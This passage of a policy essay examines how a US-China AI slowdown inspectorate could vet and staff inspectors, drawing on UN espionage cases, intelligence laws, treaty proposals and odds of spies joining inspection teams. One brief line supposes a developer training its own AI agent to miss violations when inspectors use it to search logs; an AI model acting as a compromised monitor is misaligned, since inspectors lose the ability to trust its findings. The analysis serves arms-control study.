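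The International Court of Justice reviewed that ruling in May 1987 and found, by 11 votes to three, that the tribunal had made no error about the Charter. The judges did not decide whether they would have renewed the contract. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented, arguing that the Secretary-General seemed to have believed he needed Soviet consent and so could not have given Yakimetz reasonable consideration.

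The opinion did not give governments a formal veto over renewals, but a seconded official could see that breaking with their home government would probably end their job. An inspector in that position might hesitate to sign a report that embarrassed that government, even if nobody ever issued an instruction.

Moscow's position on Yakimetz resembled Washington's argument about Hinton. Each government treated a UN post as partly its own and thought a citizen it had disowned no longer counted as one of its people. If an AI agreement promised the United States and China equal numbers of inspectors, they would have to decide what happened when an inspector from one country sought asylum in the other.

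### China's officials abroad

The public evidence on recent Chinese practice is mostly a few prominent cases, none involving an arms inspector. In 2017 UN security guards removed Dolkun Isa, a campaigner for China's Uyghur minority, from a forum at UN headquarters. Wu Hongbo, the Chinese diplomat who then headed the UN's economic and social department, later said on Chinese television that he had ordered the removal. He added that Chinese officials must defend their country's interests when its sovereignty and security are at stake. His statement is unusually good evidence because it came from the official himself, on a channel the Chinese government controls.

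An international post does not protect a Chinese official from prosecution at home, as the case of Meng Hongwei shows. Meng, then president of Interpol, disappeared during a trip to China in September 2018, and Interpol soon received his resignation. Chinese authorities said they were investigating him for bribery, and in 2020 a court sentenced him to 13 and a half years in prison. Beijing said the case proved that its anti-corruption campaign spared nobody, while his wife called the charges political. Meng was not an ordinary member of Interpol's staff, because he was also a Chinese vice-minister and the presidency is a part-time elected office.

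Bob Pickard, the Canadian communications chief of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, resigned in 2023, saying that Communist Party members dominated the bank. China's embassy in Canada called the claim a lie, and the bank said an internal review had found no evidence to support it. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, since the bank investigated itself.

China's government says that it respects the independence of international organisations and that its citizens hold too few posts in them. The UN has listed China as under-represented in its Secretariat, which gives the second claim some support. But a government with a fair claim to more posts may still try to direct the people who fill them.

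### What Chinese law requires

American officials often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 as a reason to distrust Chinese nationals. Under Article 7, all organisations and citizens must "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask citizens for "necessary support, assistance and cooperation".

On the broad reading, a Chinese inspector in California would have to help if an agency asked. Article 7 covers every citizen and has no exception for those who live abroad or work for an international body. Another article allows the agencies to operate outside China, and a third allows detention of up to 15 days for obstructing their work, or prosecution in serious cases.

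The Chinese foreign ministry replies that critics should read the law as a whole. Article 8 requires intelligence work to be lawful and to respect people's rights. In 2018 lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued, on behalf of the telecoms company Huawei, that the law did not reach the company's foreign subsidiaries. That argument would not help an individual inspector, who is still a Chinese citizen in California. But the inspector could argue that, because China has ratified the UN Charter, breaching the Charter to help an intelligence agency would not be "in accordance with law".

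Donald Clarke, an American law professor, replied to Zhong Lun that legal limits matter little if nobody can enforce them against the security services. Jeremy Daum, who translates and analyses Chinese laws, thinks critics have overstated the duties in Article 7, but he also thinks the government's power over its citizens does not depend on it. They are probably both right that the law's text matters little in practice. A Chinese inspector with parents in Hangzhou would still be open to pressure if Beijing repealed the law.

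### What American law requires

The United States has rules for people with security clearances but no statute requiring all citizens to help its intelligence agencies. Many of the Americans best qualified to inspect AI developers may have held a clearance, perhaps at a government laboratory or a company with defence contracts.

To get a clearance, applicants fill in a long questionnaire about relatives, finances, foreign travel and foreign contacts. Under rules that took effect in 2017, people with clearances must report private foreign travel and any contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing relationships of affection or personal obligation with foreigners. An American inspector who kept a clearance and became friends with a Chinese colleague might therefore have to tell an American security officer about that colleague.

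An American inspector hired directly by the international body would normally let their security clearance lapse, but one on loan from a federal agency would probably keep it. American law gives federal employees who transfer to an international organisation a right to return to government service. That right makes recruitment easier, but it also gives inspectors a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

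Debriefing can mean a security officer reminding people who give up a clearance that their duty to protect American secrets lasts for life. It can also mean an intelligence agency asking travellers what they saw abroad, as the CIA has long done with American business people and academics. Travellers can refuse, but Beijing would have no way of knowing whether an inspector had refused.

The Chinese system is more coercive than the American one. Ozonoff and Hinton sued their own government over its security checks and won, and a Chinese citizen would have much less chance of winning such a case. But a suspicious government in Beijing could reasonably say that American inspectors also have careers to protect, reports to file and officials who want to talk to them. American officials debriefed the people they had sent to UNSCOM, for example.

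### The intern at the Criminal Court

Hiring only third-country nationals would avoid many of these conflicts, provided that the inspectorate knew their true identities. In April 2022 a man using the Brazilian identity Viktor Muller Ferreira flew to the Netherlands to begin an internship at the International Criminal Court, which had recently opened an investigation into war crimes in Ukraine. The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian military intelligence officer. Dutch immigration officials refused him entry and sent him back to Brazil, where a court convicted him of using false documents.

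Cherkasov had spent about a decade building the identity. Brazilian authorities had issued him papers based on a fraudulent birth record. His master's degree from Johns Hopkins University was real, and one of his professors there later said he had written Cherkasov a recommendation for the court. An ordinary check of passport, degree and references would have found nothing wrong. Russia did not acknowledge him as an officer and asked Brazil to extradite him as a suspected drug trafficker.

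If an AI inspectorate reserved its most sensitive posts for Brazilian or Swiss nationals, both rivals would have a reason to obtain identities of those nationalities for their officers. They could also recruit a real Brazilian, which would take much less than ten years. In the court's case, the host country's intelligence service caught the impostor.

### What an inspectorate can find out for itself

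An inspectorate can make deception harder without spies of its own. It can insist on seeing original records, call former employers and require staff to declare their finances every year, as the UN already does for many senior officials. The table gives the main checks and their limits.

| | What the inspectorate can do | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Take fingerprints, examine birth and school records, interview people who knew the candidate as a child | A false identity with good records and coached witnesses |
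| Career | Confirm degrees and jobs with universities and employers | Secret work behind a real job |
| Finances | Require declarations and bank statements | Hidden accounts and payments to relatives |
| Conflicts of interest | Ask about shares, job offers, family and government ties | Private promises and threats |

The first three checks depend on institutions in the candidate's country, some of which may belong to the government that the inspectorate is worried about. A Chinese state laboratory or an American defence contractor could confirm a false employment history.

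National intelligence services can find out what the records don't show. They intercept messages, run informers and know who many of their rivals' officers are. But a service that explains how it identified a spy may lose the source. It may also prefer to leave the spy in place to watch them or try to recruit them.

Secret evidence is also difficult for an employer to use. The United Nations Administrative Tribunal's *Bertrand v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (1955) concerned a dismissal that raised issues including wartime loyalty, undisclosed allegations and a lack of due process. An accused inspector who cannot see the evidence cannot explain that a meeting was innocent or that the evidence concerns someone else. Courts and tribunals have good reason to object to secret evidence, but governments will tell the inspectorate very little if it must disclose everything.

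If Washington warned the inspectorate that a Chinese engineer on its staff was working for Chinese intelligence, Beijing would assume that Washington just wanted to remove someone who asked difficult questions during inspections in California. The warning might rest on an intercepted message, but the head of the inspectorate could not prove that without seeing the message.

Asking each government to vouch for its own citizens would not solve the problem either. The Chinese and US governments each know more than anyone else about which of their citizens work for their intelligence services, but a government that had planted an inspector would also be the one certifying that the inspector was not an agent.

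## What AI proposals say about who would inspect

Vetting becomes a practical problem only once governments decide whose nationals will inspect and what they will see. Researchers have proposed very different answers for AI. Some would let American and Chinese inspectors read the internal messages of each other's companies, while others would rely on international staff who mostly study data remotely. Most have focused more on what inspectors should examine than on how to choose them.

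### Whose nationals would go in

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes the boldest proposal, which it calls whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI developers in both countries. They could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read messages, work logs, code and records of chip activity, but they could not change anything. The article cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's warheads as a precedent, but those inspectors saw much less. For example, the Americans who lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk had no right to enter it.

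In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose combining national inspectors with an international body. Their draft treaty would stop anyone from building AI that outperforms people at every mental task until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

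The MIRI draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ basic arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the plan in writing. This applies in every member state, so a Brazilian company would have to admit inspectors from both countries. The two countries could also supply auditors to work inside organisations whose research is hard to tell apart from banned research.

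Leklem and Maheshwari prefer inspection by a treaty body. They would model a new organisation on the OPCW, partly because of how it involves industry, and they oppose giving the IAEA the job. Its staff would start with data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. They would visit a site if the data looked odd or a member asked, and would routinely check the most important facilities. Unusual computing activity could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another.

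Daley imagines a secretariat that the parties govern jointly. It would receive narrow records of chip use and request managed access only when the evidence suggested a breach. Joint control does not determine who would work there, so the secretariat could employ mainly Americans and Chinese, or nobody from either country.

Harack and colleagues point out that foreign inspectors could check a developer directly or rely on the work of the country's own regulator, though they take no position on whether AI needs an international institution. They expect inspected states to prefer relying on the regulator, because doing so can keep the most valuable secrets inside the country. American and Chinese inspectors would then each enter their own country's laboratories. In the test-ban talks, American negotiators dismissed a similar arrangement as self-inspection.

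| Proposal | Who would inspect | Where | What they could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | American and Chinese inspectors | Offices and data centres of frontier AI developers | Messages, work logs, code, computing records, people at work |
| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors, plus a technical body | Data centres, chip factories, some research organisations, suspected sites | Chips, training code and data, researchers in interviews |
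| Harack and colleagues | Left open | Data centres, and a shared facility in a neutral country | Hardware, and selected code, data or models |
| Leklem and Maheshwari | Staff of a new treaty organisation | Top facilities and sites with unusual activity | Mostly monitoring data, with visits as a backstop |
| Daley | Staff of a jointly governed secretariat | Sites where the evidence suggests a breach | Records of chip use, then managed access |

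### Who could stop an inspection

If American intelligence found signs of a hidden data centre in China, the United States could request a challenge inspection under the MIRI draft. The council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, and China, as one of its two members, could veto it. The accused state has no such veto under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

If Beijing agreed, it would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Both governments would have to approve the team, and the technical body would help keep lists of acceptable people. During the wait, officials from a member state could search people and vehicles leaving the site, which chemical inspectors cannot do, but searches would not stop anyone from deleting a model or sending it over a network.

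Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to make up for some of these weaknesses, with each country running its own verification effort alongside the technical body. A veto would also look suspicious, but the other side could not safely treat it as proof of cheating, because a government with legitimate military secrets at the site would have a reason to use its veto too.

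The MIRI draft would let an American inspector block a permitted Chinese training run by withholding approval, without having to give a reason, and Chinese inspectors could do the same to American companies. This power would be unusual, as American and Russian missile inspectors could report a problem but could not shut down a factory. Because each side could block the other's runs, both would have some reason to be fair. Brazil would have no inspectors with a similar power over American or Chinese companies, so it could not retaliate if an American or Chinese inspector blocked a Brazilian run.

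These are early ideas. Scher and colleagues write that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they expect others to revise their numbers.

### What a chip count reveals and what a research log reveals

The MIRI draft would require governments to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. An inspector could check the chips in a building against the serial numbers in the register while learning almost nothing about how the owner trains its models.

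Counting chips would take many people, but engineers who understand servers and cables could do most of the work without being AI experts. Harack and colleagues note that the world already has millions of AI chips, far too many to inspect repeatedly in detail. They propose that inspectors check all the hardware in a data centre at the start, then return after repairs, for challenge inspections or at random.

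The register would still be sensitive. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist revealing where all their chips are. Scher and colleagues even see an advantage in concentrating chips in known places, because governments could more easily watch and attack them if the agreement broke down. Using Swiss inspectors would not remove this danger, because a list of locations is just as useful to an attacker no matter who compiled it. Restricting who receives the list would help more than restricting the inspectors' nationality.

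A research log, by contrast, might record that a team in California spent four months on a new training method and abandoned it because it failed on large models. A Chinese inspector could easily remember that and save a company in Hangzhou four months of work by passing it on. But the inspector may need to read the same log to find out whether the team was doing banned research, so there is no easy way to show only the relevant part.

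| Task | What it helps to establish | What else it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Whether the hardware matches the declaration | The location and scale of computing power |
| Measuring power use and network traffic | Whether the chips are busy, and perhaps what kind of work they are doing | The timing of experiments and breakdowns |
| Checking code before a training run | Whether the planned methods are allowed | The developer's techniques |
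| Reading logs and messages | Whether people or AI systems are doing banned research | Failed experiments, future plans and security weaknesses |
| Interviewing researchers | Whether anyone has seen a violation | Almost anything the researchers know |

Staffing rules should reflect these differences. Two rival states could reasonably let each other's nationals count chips under escort, because the inspectors would learn little. The two states would want much tighter control over who read logs or code. A single nationality rule for the whole inspectorate would probably be too strict for chip counting or too loose for research records.

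Interviews may prove little, even though they reveal a lot of information. Harack and colleagues warn that a government that wanted to cheat could keep witnesses away from inspectors or employ only loyal people on the secret project. The MIRI draft lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from a foreign interrogator but might also deter a potential whistleblower from speaking.

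A large developer would also produce more messages and logs than any team of inspectors could read. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could use the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search for violations. The company could train its own agent to miss violations. An outside agent might be more reliable, but it would read everything and, unlike a person, could keep an exact copy. Washington and Beijing would then have to agree on whose software to trust, as well as whose citizens to trust as inspectors.

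### Reading secrets in a controlled room

Harack and colleagues have the most detailed plan for letting people examine sensitive code or models. Both governments would verify the hardware, staff and security of a data centre, preferably one in a neutral country. The inspected state would bring its code or models there, and software that both sides had reviewed would test them. The computers would use confidential computing, hardware protections that let a program process data without showing it to the other side.

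A human assessor would step in if the automatic tests could not settle a question. The inspected state would have to approve any material the assessor saw, and the assessor could report only whether it complied. The inspection room has some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled places.

The facility could erase a computer's memory at the end of the process, but assessors would still remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues therefore consider banning former assessors from working for any government or major AI company for several years. They also consider a more extreme option, in which assessors would live and work for years in a place with no outside network connection, but think this would be unworkable in most cases. They suggest giving assessors the most sensitive material early in their term, followed by less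 sensitive work while travel restrictions still apply.

A ban of a few years might be long enough for many AI secrets to go out of date, if the technology changes as quickly as Leklem and Maheshwari think. The ban would also make the job much less attractive.

The one-word report guards against espionage but makes partiality harder to detect. An assessor who wrongly cleared a Chinese model would give no reasons that American experts could examine. The two governments could use one assessor from each country, but they would then need a rule for cases where the assessors disagreed. An assessor from a third country could break the tie, though both governments would have to trust that person even more than the other two.

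### Evaluators already inside American laboratories

Outside evaluators have begun to see some of what whole-lab inspectors would see. In October 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared these staff to the examiners regulators place inside banks. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

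OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that set the scope of each group's work. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements show that outsiders can work inside a frontier AI developer and still criticise it. METR said in November that an Anthropic risk report from August had understated how much AI progress was accelerating. But the companies chose to let these evaluators in and agreed the terms with them. No rival government sent the evaluators, and the companies did not have to fear that they would pass what they learned to the Chinese government.

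METR's first results also show that developers may want to keep the most useful evidence secret. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Redaction works only if the evaluator keeps the evidence secret, so it would not protect Anthropic from a Chinese inspector who had already read it.

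### Whether the secrets leak anyway

AI Frontiers answers these worries by arguing that an inspector would give a rival little that it could not steal. Employees move between companies, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal chat systems. Foreign governments can also bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks or tamper with hardware.

Harack and colleagues accept that inspection does not harm security when a rival's spies have already learned everything an inspector could see. But they do not expect intelligence agencies to provide that knowledge reliably, or to both sides equally.

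American accusations about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, are a useful test. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

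If the accusations are true, Chinese companies gain some of the value of American models by distilling them. But a company can distil a model by asking it questions, as any customer can, and this does not reveal how the developer trained the model, which experiments failed or what the developer plans to try next. Distillation is therefore good evidence that rivals can copy some abilities, but not that they can already read research logs.

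Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either way, Washington evidently considers leaks harmful, and it would struggle to explain why inspectors from China, which it accuses of copying, should have access to far more than American models' answers.

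The claim that secrets leak anyway also weakens the case for inspectors. A government that could easily steal its rival's research could also find out whether the rival was breaking the agreement. The best reply is that stealing one useful idea is much easier than establishing that no banned project exists. Inspectors would therefore still be useful, but for the same reason they would learn things that spies had missed.

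The claim would be more persuasive once a slowdown had begun, because a new training method is worth less to a country that isn't allowed to use it. But inspectors would still know what they had learned after the agreement ended, and a government that expected the agreement to collapse would worry about that from the start.

### Checking what inspectors collected

Daley wants monitoring to have a property he calls filterability. The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else instead of relying on inspectors to ignore irrelevant secrets, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told.

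A data centre could send the secretariat a record showing that a training run stayed below the limit, without sending the code or the training data. The Chinese government could examine the record before it left a data centre in Hangzhou. The government could later inspect an access log to see which secretariat employees had opened the record and whether they had deleted it on time. Iraq had no such way to check what UNSCOM's equipment collected.

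Daley points out that a series of simple reports might together reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could combine these reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity data, and analyse them again years later with better AI. Daley would therefore have a technical body test what repeated requests reveal in combination, and limit how long anyone could keep the data.

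Daley acknowledges that although researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, nobody has shown that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile government. He also accepts that the rules could not control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

The MIRI draft would have trouble meeting this standard. Under it, challenge inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. The technical body can ask a developer for copies of a model during and after training. If those copies count as information relevant to compliance, the American government could lawfully receive a Chinese company's model. The negotiators would have to decide which rule takes precedence.

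A more basic difficulty with whole-lab inspection is that a company can log every file an inspector opens but cannot check what the inspector remembers or later tells their government. Filtering works much better on machines and written records than on people, which is another reason to have as few people as possible reading research.

### Paying people who could do the job

Even at the bottom of the range Leklem and Maheshwari give, a senior engineer working on frontier AI earns nearly four times as much as the best-paid nuclear or chemical inspector.

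Two large governments could afford the difference, since a hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. It is less clear whether an international organisation could pay some inspectors many times more than their managers, or whether its other members would agree to contribute.

Borrowing staff would save money but bring back familiar conflicts of interest. A developer could lend an engineer and keep paying the salary, but that engineer would be inspecting the employer's competitors. A government could top up the salary instead, which would give the inspector a financial reason to please that government.

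Most inspectors would count chips or check seals, and could come from ordinary data centres rather than from among the best-paid engineers. The inspectorate would need only a small group who could read a developer's code and recognise a disguised experiment. That group would be hard to find, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. In 2025 David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Assessors would need to understand the work of such people, even if they could not build a frontier model themselves.

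### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The two governments' public plans are much more modest than any of these proposals. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a new government dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes the dialogue as a chance to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the summit produced no joint statement or new rules on AI.

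The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* said Beijing seemed keener to publicize the dialogue than Washington, which at first issued no matching statement. The Asia Society also expected disagreements over access, verification and security to threaten the talks. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, was more hopeful, saying the meeting had made the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

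In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Washington kept its chip export controls out of the talks. Chinese state media called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026) observed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the talks continued despite American accusations of AI theft.

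The two presidents agreed on the alert channel later that month, although Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November Bessent said the governments also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the governments had made no commitment to slow development. Comparing test methods does not require either country to admit the other's inspectors.

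In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the American experts MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange of technical practices and oppose an arms-control-style deal for now. They want delegations to include both senior officials and technical experts because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled.

Even this limited contact has intelligence value. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who read that would have good reason to wonder whether American inspectors would also be gathering intelligence.

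The alert channel will raise a small version of the staffing problem before any inspectorate exists, because someone in each capital will have to receive a warning, judge whether it is genuine and decide how much to reveal in reply. By mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would do this, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

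## Choosing staff whom Washington and Beijing could both accept

An example with an invented design and figures can show what it would take to hire people whom both governments would let in. Suppose the United States and China set up an inspectorate of 300 people, who make 50 visits a year to AI developers and data centres in both countries. Of these staff, 260 check hardware, and the other 40 are readers, who understand AI research well enough to examine code and research logs.

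### From 600 applicants to a list of 300

Suppose an inspectorate has 300 places and 600 qualified people apply. If each government independently refuses 40 percent of the applicants, Washington accepts 360 people and Beijing accepts 60 percent of those, which leaves 216. The inspectorate then has 84 places empty, even though each government accepted most of the applicants.

The result depends heavily on how many people both governments refuse. If they refused the same 240 people, 360 would remain, but only 120 would remain if they refused entirely different people. The overlap would probably be small, because the same fact can reassure one government and alarm the other. Ten years at an American national laboratory, for example, would help an applicant with Washington and hurt them with Beijing. The number of people acceptable to both might therefore be well below 216.

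Governments might also refuse whole groups. If 200 applicants come from the American camp, 200 from the Chinese camp and 200 from elsewhere, and each government refuses everyone in the other's camp, only the 200 from elsewhere would be acceptable to both.

The inspectorate would have more people to choose from if each inspector needed consent only from the state they were going to inspect, rather than from both Washington and Beijing. The table compares the two rules, and its last row adds a limit on refusals.

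| Assumption | Can inspect in the United States | Can inspect in China | Acceptable to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 applicants, each government refuses 40 percent independently | 360 | 360 | 216 |
| 600 applicants, each government refuses the other's camp | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| 300 names, each government may refuse up to 30 | At least 270 | At least 270 | At least 240 |

If only the inspected state must consent, as in the second row, half of the 400 people who could inspect in California would be from the American camp, and Beijing would have little reason to believe them if they found nothing wrong. Requiring the inspected state's consent protects its secrets, but the other government also needs some say over who reports on its rival.

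Limiting refusals gives both governments a say in staffing while excluding fewer candidates. The inspectorate chooses 300 people, and each government may refuse up to 30 of them without explanation. At worst, the two governments refuse 60 different people, and 240 remain.

Each government's limit of 30 would have to cover all its refusals still in force, so a government that had reached it could refuse someone else only by withdrawing an earlier refusal. If the allowance renewed every year, the two governments could together refuse 300 people in five years, as many as the whole inspectorate.

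The limit on refusals would also have to apply separately to readers and hardware inspectors. Otherwise one government could use all 30 of its refusals on the 40 readers, and the other could refuse the remaining ten. If each government may refuse at most a tenth of each group, at least 32 readers and 208 hardware inspectors remain.

If a government had good evidence against a 31st person, it could give a reason from a short agreed list, like the one in New START, and a panel would decide within a month. Until then, the inspector could work in that country only as a hardware inspector. This would protect research secrets without letting the government empty the list of inspectors.

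Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to agree to a limit on refusing inspectors, since both can refuse nuclear and chemical inspectors as often as they like. But Washington accepted a stricter rule with Moscow, and a limit is easier to accept if an unwelcome inspector cannot learn much.

### Where the experts are

The assumption of three equal groups is close to the data on where AI researchers work. The Economist traced the employers of almost 4,000 researchers whose papers appeared at the December 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest AI conference. About 37 percent worked for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, which leaves about 31 percent elsewhere. If the 600 applicants split the same way, about 186 would work outside both countries.

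The result changes if governments also consider where people studied. In the same sample, 51 percent had taken their first degree in China and 12 percent in the United States. Many of the remaining 37 percent now work for American institutions. Excluding those people leaves at most about 27 percent, or 165 of the 600 applicants, who took their first degree outside both countries and also work outside both.

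That group could shrink further, because it includes Britons, Canadians and Japanese, whom Beijing might see as aligned with Washington. It is also scattered, and even Britain has only a small share of the world's AI talent, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Figures from another conference suggest an even smaller pool. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) put the American share of papers there at about 32 percent and the combined share of mainland China and Hong Kong at more than half. If those shares do not overlap, everyone else produced less than a fifth of the papers.

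Conference papers are an imperfect guide to who could inspect a frontier AI developer. The Economist points out that Chinese academics may have more to gain from presenting, since their promotion often depends on it, and that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive companies. The data therefore probably understates the American share of people who know how to build the most capable models. It may also overstate the third-country share, because much of that knowledge exists only inside American and Chinese companies. A Brazilian who can recognise a disguised training experiment may well have learned to do so in San Francisco, which would matter to Beijing.

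China can also shrink the pool of candidates before anyone applies. In May 2026 it began requiring top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that companies were asking senior researchers to hand over their passports.

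Beijing seems to have introduced these controls to keep technology from leaking to the United States. But they would also let it decide which Chinese experts could apply, and those decisions would not count towards its 30 refusals. The agreement would have to require both governments to let any qualified citizen apply and anyone selected travel. Beijing would find this hard to accept for the engineers it values most. The inspectorate might have to settle for Chinese readers from universities or people who had left a developer a year or two earlier.

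### Applicants with ties to both countries

An applicant born in Wuhan might have earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh, become a Canadian citizen ten years ago and still have parents in Wuhan. Washington may worry about the parents, and Beijing about the years in North America. Many people have backgrounds like this, and they are often very well qualified. About 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from a Chinese university, roughly the same share as had one from an American university.

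Research on where such people end up is little help in judging an individual. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

A Hoover Institution study published in June 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. It found that 80 of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers had at some time been affiliated with an American institution. Most of the 80 were now in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States had returned, and a longer stay did not make returning less likely.

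The two results are compatible because Sheehan and Zhuang began with people who were in the United States, while the Hoover study began with people who had written papers for a Chinese company. Neither study measures loyalty. Chinese-born researchers who had moved home told The Economist about a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families, which are ordinary reasons for moving.

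Suspicion based on origin also has a poor record. Sheehan and Zhuang recall that American prosecutors brought several prominent cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the American government had racially profiled them. An inspectorate that treated emigrants this way would lose good applicants and give the rest reason to resent it.

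In the illustration, citizenship rather than birthplace or ancestry decides which group an applicant belongs to, so the applicant from Wuhan counts as Canadian. Someone with two citizenships counts as a national of both countries, so a French-American could not fill a place reserved for third countries. Without that rule, either rival could fill those places with its own dual nationals. China does not recognise dual nationality, so few people would officially be citizens of both rivals.

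The inspectorate asks every applicant the same questions about relatives, property, debts and job offers. The answers would identify an applicant with parents in Wuhan, but also an American with a brother at the Pentagon. AI Frontiers singles out Chinese nationals at American developers as people a government could bribe or coerce. Anyone with family in China does face a risk of coercion, but a government can bribe people of any nationality.

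Either government could still refuse the Canadian, but the limit on refusals gives emigrants some protection. A government that wanted to exclude everyone born in China would soon use up its refusals. Refused inspectors work in the other country or at headquarters for the same pay. The inspectorate does not publish refusals, because future employers might take one as proof of spying.

### What vetting would miss

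An international body can check records and references but will struggle to uncover an agent with a good cover story. Imagine that three of the 300 inspectors secretly serve a government, and that the inspectorate picks each team of four at random. The chance that a team includes none of the three is

(297/300) × (296/299) × (295/298) × (294/297) ≈ 0.96

About 4 percent of teams would include an agent. The inspectorate makes 50 visits a year. If it draws each team independently, the chance that all 50 teams are free of agents is 0.96 to the 50th power, or about 13 percent. The chance that at least one team includes an agent is therefore about 87 percent.

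Better vetting would help less than one might expect. A new check that caught two of the three agents but wrongly flagged 5 percent of the 297 honest inspectors would flag about 17 people, 15 of them innocent. Even if the inspectorate dismissed all 17, the remaining agent would have about an even chance of joining at least one team during the year.

Nobody knows how many of a real inspectorate's staff would be spies. Three in 300 may be too low, given the American estimate that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers. But unless the number is zero, a spy will probably get into a sensitive site eventually. The inspectorate therefore has to limit what each inspector can learn, even if that inspector has passed every check.

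Choosing teams at random still has some value. Any particular agent has only about a 1.3 percent chance of joining a given visit, so an intelligence service could not count on getting its agent into the laboratory it cared about most. Each government could seal a random number in an envelope, and the sum of the two numbers would select the team, so neither government could steer the result without knowing the other's number.

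The odds are much worse for small groups of specialists. If 20 of the 40 readers come from third countries and each visit uses one of them, an agent among those 20 has a 5 percent chance of joining each visit. Over 50 visits, the agent has about a 92 percent chance of joining at least one. An intelligence service with only one agent to place would aim for this group.

### Four ways to form a team

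The next table compares four possible teams for an inspection in Hangzhou. An inspection in California would reverse the American and Chinese roles. The ratings are judgments, since there is no AI inspectorate to draw evidence from.

| Team of four | Leakage to the United States | Bias | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
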